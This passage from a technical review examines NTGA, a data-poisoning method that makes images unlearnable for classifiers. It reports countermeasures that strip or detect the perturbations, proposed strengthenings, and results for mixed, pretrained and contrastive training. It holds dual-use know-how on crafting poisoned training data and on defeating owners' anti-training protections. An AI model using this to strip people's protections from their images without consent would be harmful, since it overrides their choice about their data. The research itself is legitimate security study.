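Projection works on NTGA because the perturbations within a class point in similar directions, so a few directions account for most of the pattern. It fails on error-maximizing noise, where ResNet-18 reached only 14.74% accuracy. Those perturbations are also linearly separable, but the classifier is trained on whole images rather than on the perturbations alone. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the classifier's weights resemble those learned from clean data, and suggest that the perturbations are too diverse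 for it to isolate. Projection therefore removes real differences between the classes and leaves most of the noise.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that a linear classifier fitted whole NTGA images almost perfectly but reached only 76.12% training accuracy on images with error-maximizing noise.

Subtracting each class's average image would be simpler, but when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried it on two attacks, synthetic noise and the one-pixel shortcut, accuracy was about 13%. The method also can't be applied to the new images a network has to classify, because their classes are unknown.

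Projection works better on some datasets and networks than on others. The vision transformer reached 66.19% accuracy on projected NTGA images, almost six points less than with adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, removing the required 100 directions cut ResNet-18's accuracy on clean data from 74.14% to 26.78%. Larger photographs have many more dimensions, so removing some should do less harm.

### Compression and augmentation

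*Image Shortcut Squeezing* describes an even simpler approach, converting the images to greyscale or saving them as low-quality JPEG files before training. On NTGA data, greyscale raised accuracy to 74.32% and JPEG to 69.49%. Compression took about a seventh as long as adversarial training.

Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, usually with weights of about 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11. If a perturbation raises red by 8 and lowers blue by 8, the average changes by only about 1.5. NTGA's perturbations seem to rely partly on colour, since they shift the hue of the ImageNet photographs. JPEG compression rounds fine detail more coarsely than gradual changes, so it should affect NTGA's smooth patterns less. Hapuarachchi and Xiong propose searching for the mixture of colour channels that best neutralises NTGA, but report no results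 for such a search.

*Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* describes a method that adds transformed copies of the images to the training set. The transformations include blurring, shrinking or expanding bright areas, and copying one colour channel over the others. The trainer tries one transformation at a time, retrains the network, and keeps the new copies if accuracy on clean test images improves. The final training set is up to six times as large as the original. Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues call the improvement over orthogonal projection on NTGA data very significant. They used pretrained VGG networks, though, and projection may do worse with those than the 82.21% it reached with ResNet-18.

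A practical weakness of this search is that it needs labeled clean images to choose the transformations and settings, even though it never trains on them. The experiments used 10,000 clean test images. A trainer with that many might do better to train on them, since Yu and colleagues got good results from half as many. Choosing transformations by test accuracy also makes the final accuracy somewhat higher than it would be on new images.

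Other methods choose transformations by their effect on the loss, so they don't require clean images. UEraser, introduced by Qin, Gao and colleagues in 2023, makes several randomly distorted versions of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but UEraser greatly distorts colour and shape instead of slightly changing each pixel. One operation shuffles the colour channels, which should especially disrupt a pattern that relies on hue.

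Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to improve on this with a search over up to 18 operations. They train a surrogate model on the altered images until it learns the pattern, then use gradient ascent to find combinations of operations that raise the surrogate's loss, with a penalty for changing the picture's content too much. A distortion that breaks the pattern should raise the loss sharply, because the surrogate depends on that pattern.

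The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy when the trainer applies the same treatment to clean training data.

| Countermeasure | Measured by | NTGA data | Clean data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 84.85 | 87.16 |
| Orthogonal projection | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 82.21 | 90.16 |
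| Greyscale | *Image Shortcut Squeezing* | 74.32 | – |
| JPEG | *Image Shortcut Squeezing* | 69.49 | – |
| Random choice of operations | Dang and colleagues | 80.28 | 94.78 |
| Gradient-based search | Dang and colleagues | 85.88 | – |
| UEraser | Dang and colleagues | 90.21 | 91.93 |

UEraser gives the best result, within two points of what it achieves on clean data. Although it uses only three operations, it also beat the new gradient-based search on NTGA data with ResNet-50 (90.75% against 86.68%) and MobileNet-V2 (88.83% against 83.28%), so it is still the better tool for a trainer.

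Dang and colleagues attribute the 5.6-point gain over random choice to the gradient, but some of it could come from greyscale if random choice did not include that operation. They ran the gradient search on NTGA data once with greyscale among the operations and once without it, using different surrogates, and the random-choice figures in the two comparisons are identical.

The search also has to be run on data from the same attack. When Dang and colleagues searched on error-minimizing noise and applied the result to NTGA data, ResNet-18 reached only 54.95% accuracy. They suggest this is because NTGA's perturbations are less linearly separable than error-minimizing noise, but that seems unlikely, since other groups separated NTGA's perturbations perfectly with a linear classifier. A difference in colour or smoothness is at least as plausible an explanation.

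### Purification and ensembles

Purification methods use a generative model to rebuild each image without its perturbation. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie introduced one called AVATAR in 2023. As Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe it, the method adds random noise to each released image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The noise hides the faint perturbation, and the diffusion model replaces it with natural-looking detail. AVATAR works against NTGA and outperformed common augmentations that blank out parts of images or mix images together. However, it needs a diffusion model trained on suitable images, which may be hard to find for specialised data such as medical scans.

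In 2024, Yi Yu, Wang and colleagues purified images with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They limited how much information the code can carry, so the network has to use it for the main content of the picture. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, Yi Yu's group reports better results against NTGA than AVATAR's.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong found in 2025 that ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, can learn from NTGA data after slight changes to the usual procedure. A plain vote should not help much if every model has learned the same pattern, because the models will tend to make the same mistakes.

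### Detecting the perturbations

A trainer can often detect NTGA with the linear classifier from the first step of orthogonal projection. This classifier fits NTGA images far better than clean ones, so near-perfect training accuracy is a strong warning sign. Zhu, Yu and Gao based a detection algorithm on this property in 2024, and Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that it covers NTGA.

The test requires far more images than there are pixel values in each image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labels on the roughly 2,200 training photographs in the two-class ImageNet data. The trainer could shrink the photographs first, which would leave NTGA's smooth patterns largely intact, or measure the classifier's accuracy on released images that it did not train on.

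The test also fails to detect autoregressive noise, because a linear classifier fits those images barely better than clean ones. But a trainer who runs the test on NTGA data learns that the images have been perturbed and has already done most of what projection requires.

### Proposed repairs

Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest several ways to strengthen NTGA, and they present all of them as future work without testing them.

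One suggestion is to use an adversarially trained surrogate, as robust error-minimizing noise does. This is difficult for NTGA because its surrogate is a formula that involves no training. In adversarial training, the images change at every step in response to the current weights, so K_nn changes too and the formula no longer applies. The owner could instead train a finite network adversarially and use its kernel, but this adds a training step that NTGA otherwise avoids. Such a kernel differs from the one that ordinary training produces, so the perturbations would probably differ as well.

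The inequality of Tao and colleagues also limits what any repair to NTGA can achieve. As long as no pixel changes by more than ε, a trainer who uses ρ = ε and reaches a low adversarial loss will have a low loss on the original images. A repaired NTGA could make that adversarial loss harder to lower, or force the trainer to use a larger ρ and accept lower accuracy and longer computing time. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also suggest borrowing from the one-pixel shortcut, which avoids the inequality by changing a pixel by more than ε, but this would make the change easier to see and remove.

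Building augmentation into the optimisation looks more practical. To prepare for greyscale, the owner could compute every kernel value from greyscale versions of the perturbed images, and the gradient would still reach the original pixels through the chain rule. JPEG is harder to handle because it rounds numbers, which makes its gradient zero almost everywhere, so the owner would need a smooth approximation. Averaging over many transformations would multiply the time needed to craft the perturbations, which is already about five hours for CIFAR-10. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tests this kind of adaptation on error-minimizing and synthetic noise but not on NTGA.

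The remaining suggestions are to make the perturbations less linearly separable and to use several surrogates at once. Reducing separability would make projection and the simple detection test less effective, but it might also weaken the attack, which relies on patterns that are easy to learn.

Dang and colleagues argue that a trainer can respond to an owner who makes a pattern immune to greyscale, because their search will shift to other operations that still raise the loss. They have not tested this against such an owner.

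### Images that are already public

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022) made a more general objection. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues summarise it, nobody can change data after publishing it, so the protection has to withstand future methods as well as current ones. A trainer who fails today can keep the files and try again later.

Yuan and Wu published NTGA in July 2021, five months after Tao and colleagues released their argument for adversarial training. Projection, greyscale and JPEG compression, UEraser and AVATAR all followed in 2023, so an owner who released NTGA images in 2021 could not have tested them against any of these methods.

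Trainers can also use a protection tool to generate altered images, train a model to recognize the alterations, and remove them from other images. *LightShed* describes a method that does this with publicly available tools. The method detected 99.98% of images altered by Nightshade, a tool that artists use against image generators, with no false alarms on clean images. Nobody has reported using it on NTGA, but Yuan and Wu's code is public, so a trainer could produce as many pairs of clean and altered images as needed.

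In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues find that claims of protection most often fail against countermeasures designed with the protection in mind, and that most tests still use weaker ones. An owner can switch to a stronger method for new images, but copies that trainers already hold will keep their old perturbations.

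## Mixed data, pretrained models and training without labels

Most tests of NTGA train a randomly initialized network on a labelled dataset in which every image is perturbed. In practice, trainers often combine images from several sources, start from weights pretrained on other photographs, or learn features without labels. Each of these practices weakens NTGA, even if the trainer does not know about the perturbations.

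### Mixing perturbed and clean images

Yuan and Wu perturbed different shares of CIFAR-10 and trained FNN and DenseNet121 on the mixtures. NTGA consistently lowered accuracy more than the Return Favor Attack and DeepConfuse did. But accuracy did not fall much when only part of the data was perturbed, because the networks could learn from the clean images.

The similarity vote that describes short training times gives one reason. In the two-image example, the clean training pair gave the validation image a margin a − b of +0.3, and the perturbed pair gave it −0.1. If a training set contains many such pairs and a share q of them carries perturbations, the average margin is

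0.3(1 − q) − 0.1q = 0.3 − 0.4q

which stays positive until three quarters of the pairs carry perturbations. A deep network has a further reason to resist. The pattern cannot help it fit images that lack the pattern, so it has to learn what the objects look like.

The clean images in a mixture might produce high accuracy alone, so high accuracy does not prove that the perturbations failed. A fairer test is to train one network on the whole mixture and another on only its clean part. The difference in their accuracy measures what the perturbed images contributed. Yu and colleagues ran this test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

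| Share perturbed | Clean part only | With error-minimizing images | With error-maximizing images | With synthetic-noise images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| 50% | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| 80% | 86.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 |
| 90% | 82.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 |

Adding 40,000 error-minimizing images to 10,000 clean ones, so that 80% of the training set was perturbed, raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 86.5% to 86.8%. The same 40,000 images without perturbations would have raised it by about eight points. The perturbed images helped slightly more when they made up 90% of the training set, adding about three points.

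Yu and colleagues did not include NTGA in this test. The last-layer experiment showed that networks trained on NTGA data learn some useful features, so NTGA images might contribute more to a mixture than these figures suggest.

### Worthless images or a ruined model

An owner may want only to make its own images useless for training, or to ruin any model trained on them. In the results above, the attack achieves the first goal but not the second. Yuan and Wu suggest that the first may be enough, because a trainer who gains nothing from the perturbed images has a reason to discard them.

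An owner who controls every image of one class can protect that class more effectively. When Yu and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to a single CIFAR-10 class, ResNet-18 correctly classified 2.4% of clean test images from that class and 94.6% from the other nine. They also added synthetic noise to the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The network correctly identified those 50 people 13.6% of the time and everyone else more than 80% of the time.

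*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10's bird class. The network assigned clean bird photographs to other classes but rarely mistook other animals or objects for birds. It had probably learned to recognise birds by the pattern, so a bird without the pattern looked more like another class. This protection is useful for someone who wants to avoid face recognition, and it does not require damaging the rest of the model. However, these experiments used attacks other than NTGA, whose usual objective raises the average loss over all classes.

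Ruining the whole model is much harder. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2025) trace the difficulty to a conflict in the two-level problem, where the trainer lowers the loss on clean images while the owner wants to raise it on images from the same distribution. They count NTGA among the earlier two-level methods and report that simple extensions of these methods do not overcome the conflict.

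Their Parameter Matching Attack gives the owner a different target:

1. The owner collects extra clean images to stand in for the trainer's other sources.
2. It trains a deliberately bad "destination" model on those images and on its own images with random wrong labels.
3. Alongside it, the owner trains a second model on the same extra images and on its perturbed images with their correct labels.
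4. At each step, the owner adjusts the perturbations to bring the second model's weights closer to those of the destination model.

The owner then releases the perturbed images with their correct labels. With 80% of the training images perturbed, ResNet-18 reached 60.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With seven older methods, its accuracy was between 86.4% and 93.8%. However, the 60.2% result required a perturbation limit of 25/255, about three times NTGA's. At 8/255, accuracy was 90.9%.

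Yu and Sakuma compare these figures with training on a fully clean dataset, not with training on the clean part of the mixture. They also set aside many images as the owner's stand-ins. If they divided all 50,000 training images as they describe, the 80% mixture contained about 5,600 clean images. Yu and colleagues reached 82.6% with 5,000 clean images. The attack at 25/255 therefore harmed training, but at 8/255 the perturbed images probably helped the trainer.

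The trainer can also find the bad source by training a separate model on each source and comparing the models' test accuracies. Yu and Sakuma detected the perturbed source every time with this method. The trainer then drops that source, so the owner achieves only the more modest goal of keeping its images out of the model.

Liu and colleagues argue that unlearnable examples have a fundamental limitation: they cannot substantially reduce accuracy when only part of the dataset is perturbed. The Bayes-error method described earlier appears to be an exception. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports 91.16% accuracy when training on a clean half of the data and 69.68% after adding a perturbed half. If other groups can reproduce this result, the limitation applies to most current attacks but is not universal.

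### Starting from pretrained weights

NTGA's surrogate represents networks with random starting weights, which do not favor the shape of an animal over a faint pattern. A pretrained network starts with useful features, which probably helped the ResNet50 mentioned earlier resist the perturbations.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with other attacks in *When Priors Backfire*. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on error-minimizing images reached 16.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while one pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82%. With clean data, the pretrained network reached 84.10%. When they replaced its pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones a few at a time, accuracy with the perturbed data fell steadily.

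They also ran the clean-subset comparison on a pretrained network. Accuracy was 80.52% when 80% of the training images were error-minimizing, compared with 73.88% when the network trained on the clean fifth alone. The perturbed images therefore supplied about two thirds of the gain that clean copies would have given. Yu and colleagues had found almost no gain without pretraining, so images that are nearly worthless for training from scratch can still be quite useful for training a pretrained network.

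Wang and colleagues tested NTGA in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. They started ResNet-18 from pretrained weights and froze some of its four main blocks during training. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Starting weights | Frozen blocks | NTGA data | Clean data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random | none | 11.83 | 93.40 |
| Pretrained | 3 and 4 | 14.57 | 93.42 |
| Pretrained | 1 | 29.34 | 95.21 |
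| Pretrained | 1 and 3 | 59.43 | 92.29 |
| Pretrained | 1 and 2 | 67.12 | 90.54 |

Pretraining hardly helped when the first two blocks could still change, apparently because the network relearned its early layers to pick up the pattern. Freezing those two blocks recovered most of the lost accuracy. The low learning rate that Li and colleagues used, 0.001, may have had a similar effect, which would explain why they saw a large recovery without freezing anything.

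Wang and colleagues call this effect semantic filtering. For a small perturbation δ, the output Φ of the early layers changes by approximately

Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) ≈ ∇Φ(x) · δ.

Layers trained on photographs respond mainly to the gradual, low-frequency variation that dominates natural images. The measured perturbations have relatively more energy at middle and high frequencies, so these layers respond to them only weakly. In a frozen network, features of clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two stages. A network trained from scratch amplifies the perturbation from layer to layer.

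To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues attached extra classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, which made those layers respond more strongly to the objects. With the strongest version, accuracy on NTGA data rose to 77.23%. This supports the idea that good early features weaken the attack, but frequency may not be the whole reason. NTGA's perturbations are smooth at short training times, so a filter that blocks only fine patterns should let much of them through.

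The recovery also depends on the architecture. With ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, VGG-11 reached 64.37% on NTGA data and ResNet-50 62.89%, but DenseNet-121 only 37.02%.

### Attacks built for pretrained networks

Giving the owner a pretrained surrogate is not enough alone. When Li and colleagues used one to regenerate error-minimizing noise, the trainer's accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. Their own attack, BAIT, uses one pattern per class and has two objectives. The inner objective trains the surrogate to label an image correctly when it carries its own class's pattern. The outer objective changes the patterns so that, for example, a cat image carrying the truck pattern is labeled "truck", which requires the pattern to override what the network learned about cats in pretraining.

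BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.40%. Accuracy was still only 20.58% when the trainer's network had been pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet. But a trainer with one original image can subtract BAIT's pattern, as with other class patterns. Very strong JPEG compression also raised accuracy to 68.08%.

Wang and colleagues took another approach, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, which gives perturbed images early-layer statistics like those of natural images so that the changes can pass through the filter. With ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, ResNet-18 reached 32.96% accuracy when trained on these images, compared with 66.77% for NTGA. With the strongest version of their special pretraining, accuracy under Shallow Semantic Camouflage was 55.29%.

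An owner could also try to adapt NTGA by replacing the infinite-width kernel with the kernel of a public pretrained network. The fixed-kernel approximation suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch, so NTGA's predictions might be more accurate. However, the perturbations might overfit to one set of weights. When Wang and colleagues fitted perturbations to particular ImageNet weights, the attack held accuracy to about 28% on a network with those weights, but accuracy was 45% or more on networks with different weights.

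### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network to produce features without using labels. SimCLR, a widely used version, makes two randomly distorted copies of each image. It trains the network to give the two copies similar features and different images different features. The trainer then freezes the network and fits a linear classifier to the features, using labels only at this stage.

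Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, used SimCLR to train a ResNet-18 on NTGA's CIFAR-10 images. The network reached 86.9% accuracy, against 91.3% on clean images, even though the final classifier also learned from perturbed images. That is slightly better than adversarial training and a few points below UEraser. A trainer could get this result without knowing that the images were perturbed.

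A pattern tied to the label is useful in ordinary training because it predicts the label. In contrastive training, the network learns without labels to distinguish each image from all the others, including those of its own class, and a pattern that many of them share does not help with that. SimCLR's greyscale, colour changes and crops of different sizes also disrupt a pattern based on hue or position. The final classifier could still use the pattern, but only if the frozen features preserve it.

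Wang, Zhu and Gao compared the features learned from clean and perturbed data. They measured how close together the network places two copies of one image (alignment) and how evenly it spreads different images (uniformity). Across 16 attacks, accuracy was lower when these measures differed more from their values under clean training, with correlations of −0.82 for alignment and −0.88 for uniformity. The correlations mostly reflect the gap between ten attacks, including NTGA, that left accuracy above 86% and six that left it below 49%, so they are weak evidence about differences within each group.

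The six effective attacks were either variants of error-maximizing noise or attacks designed for contrastive learning. Error-maximizing noise contains features of real objects, which may be why it depends less on labels. Wang, Zhu and Gao strengthened both error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise by applying SimCLR's strong distortions while crafting it. Their best attack on CIFAR-10 kept accuracy at or below 35.5% under ordinary training and four contrastive methods.

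### Other data and larger collections

Wang and colleagues also tested NTGA on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. ResNet-18 trained from scratch on NTGA data reached 4.87% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 4.26% on Tiny-ImageNet. With ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, it reached 51.95% and 52.84%, so NTGA's weakness against pretraining extends beyond CIFAR-10.

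In 2021, Yuan and Wu planned to try kernels for recurrent networks and for networks with attention, which transformers use to combine parts of an input. They also planned tests on healthcare and music services. In 2026, Hapuarachchi and Xiong still listed real-world data, other data types, and distributed and unsupervised learning as directions for future NTGA work. The SimCLR result covers one part of unsupervised learning.

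NTGA would be easier to extend to audio than to text, because an owner can change a sound wave by small amounts. Text consists of separate words or characters, so a limit like 8/255 has no direct equivalent. Researchers have adapted other unlearnable-example methods to speech, paired images and text, image segmentation and three-dimensional point clouds, but those results do not show whether NTGA would work on such data.

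Neither Yuan and Wu nor Wang and colleagues tested NTGA on the full ImageNet dataset. Besides the memory limits described earlier, ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a problem. A random block of 4,000 images would contain only about four per class, so the surrogate would predict the outcome of training on those few examples. The owner could put fewer classes in each block, but the surrogate would then represent an easier task than the trainer's.

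A dataset gathered from across the web would combine most of these difficulties. One owner's images would usually be a tiny share of it, and the trainer might not use class labels. The mixed-data results suggest that NTGA would have little effect on the overall accuracy of a model trained on such a dataset, but they do not show how much the model would still learn from the owner's images.
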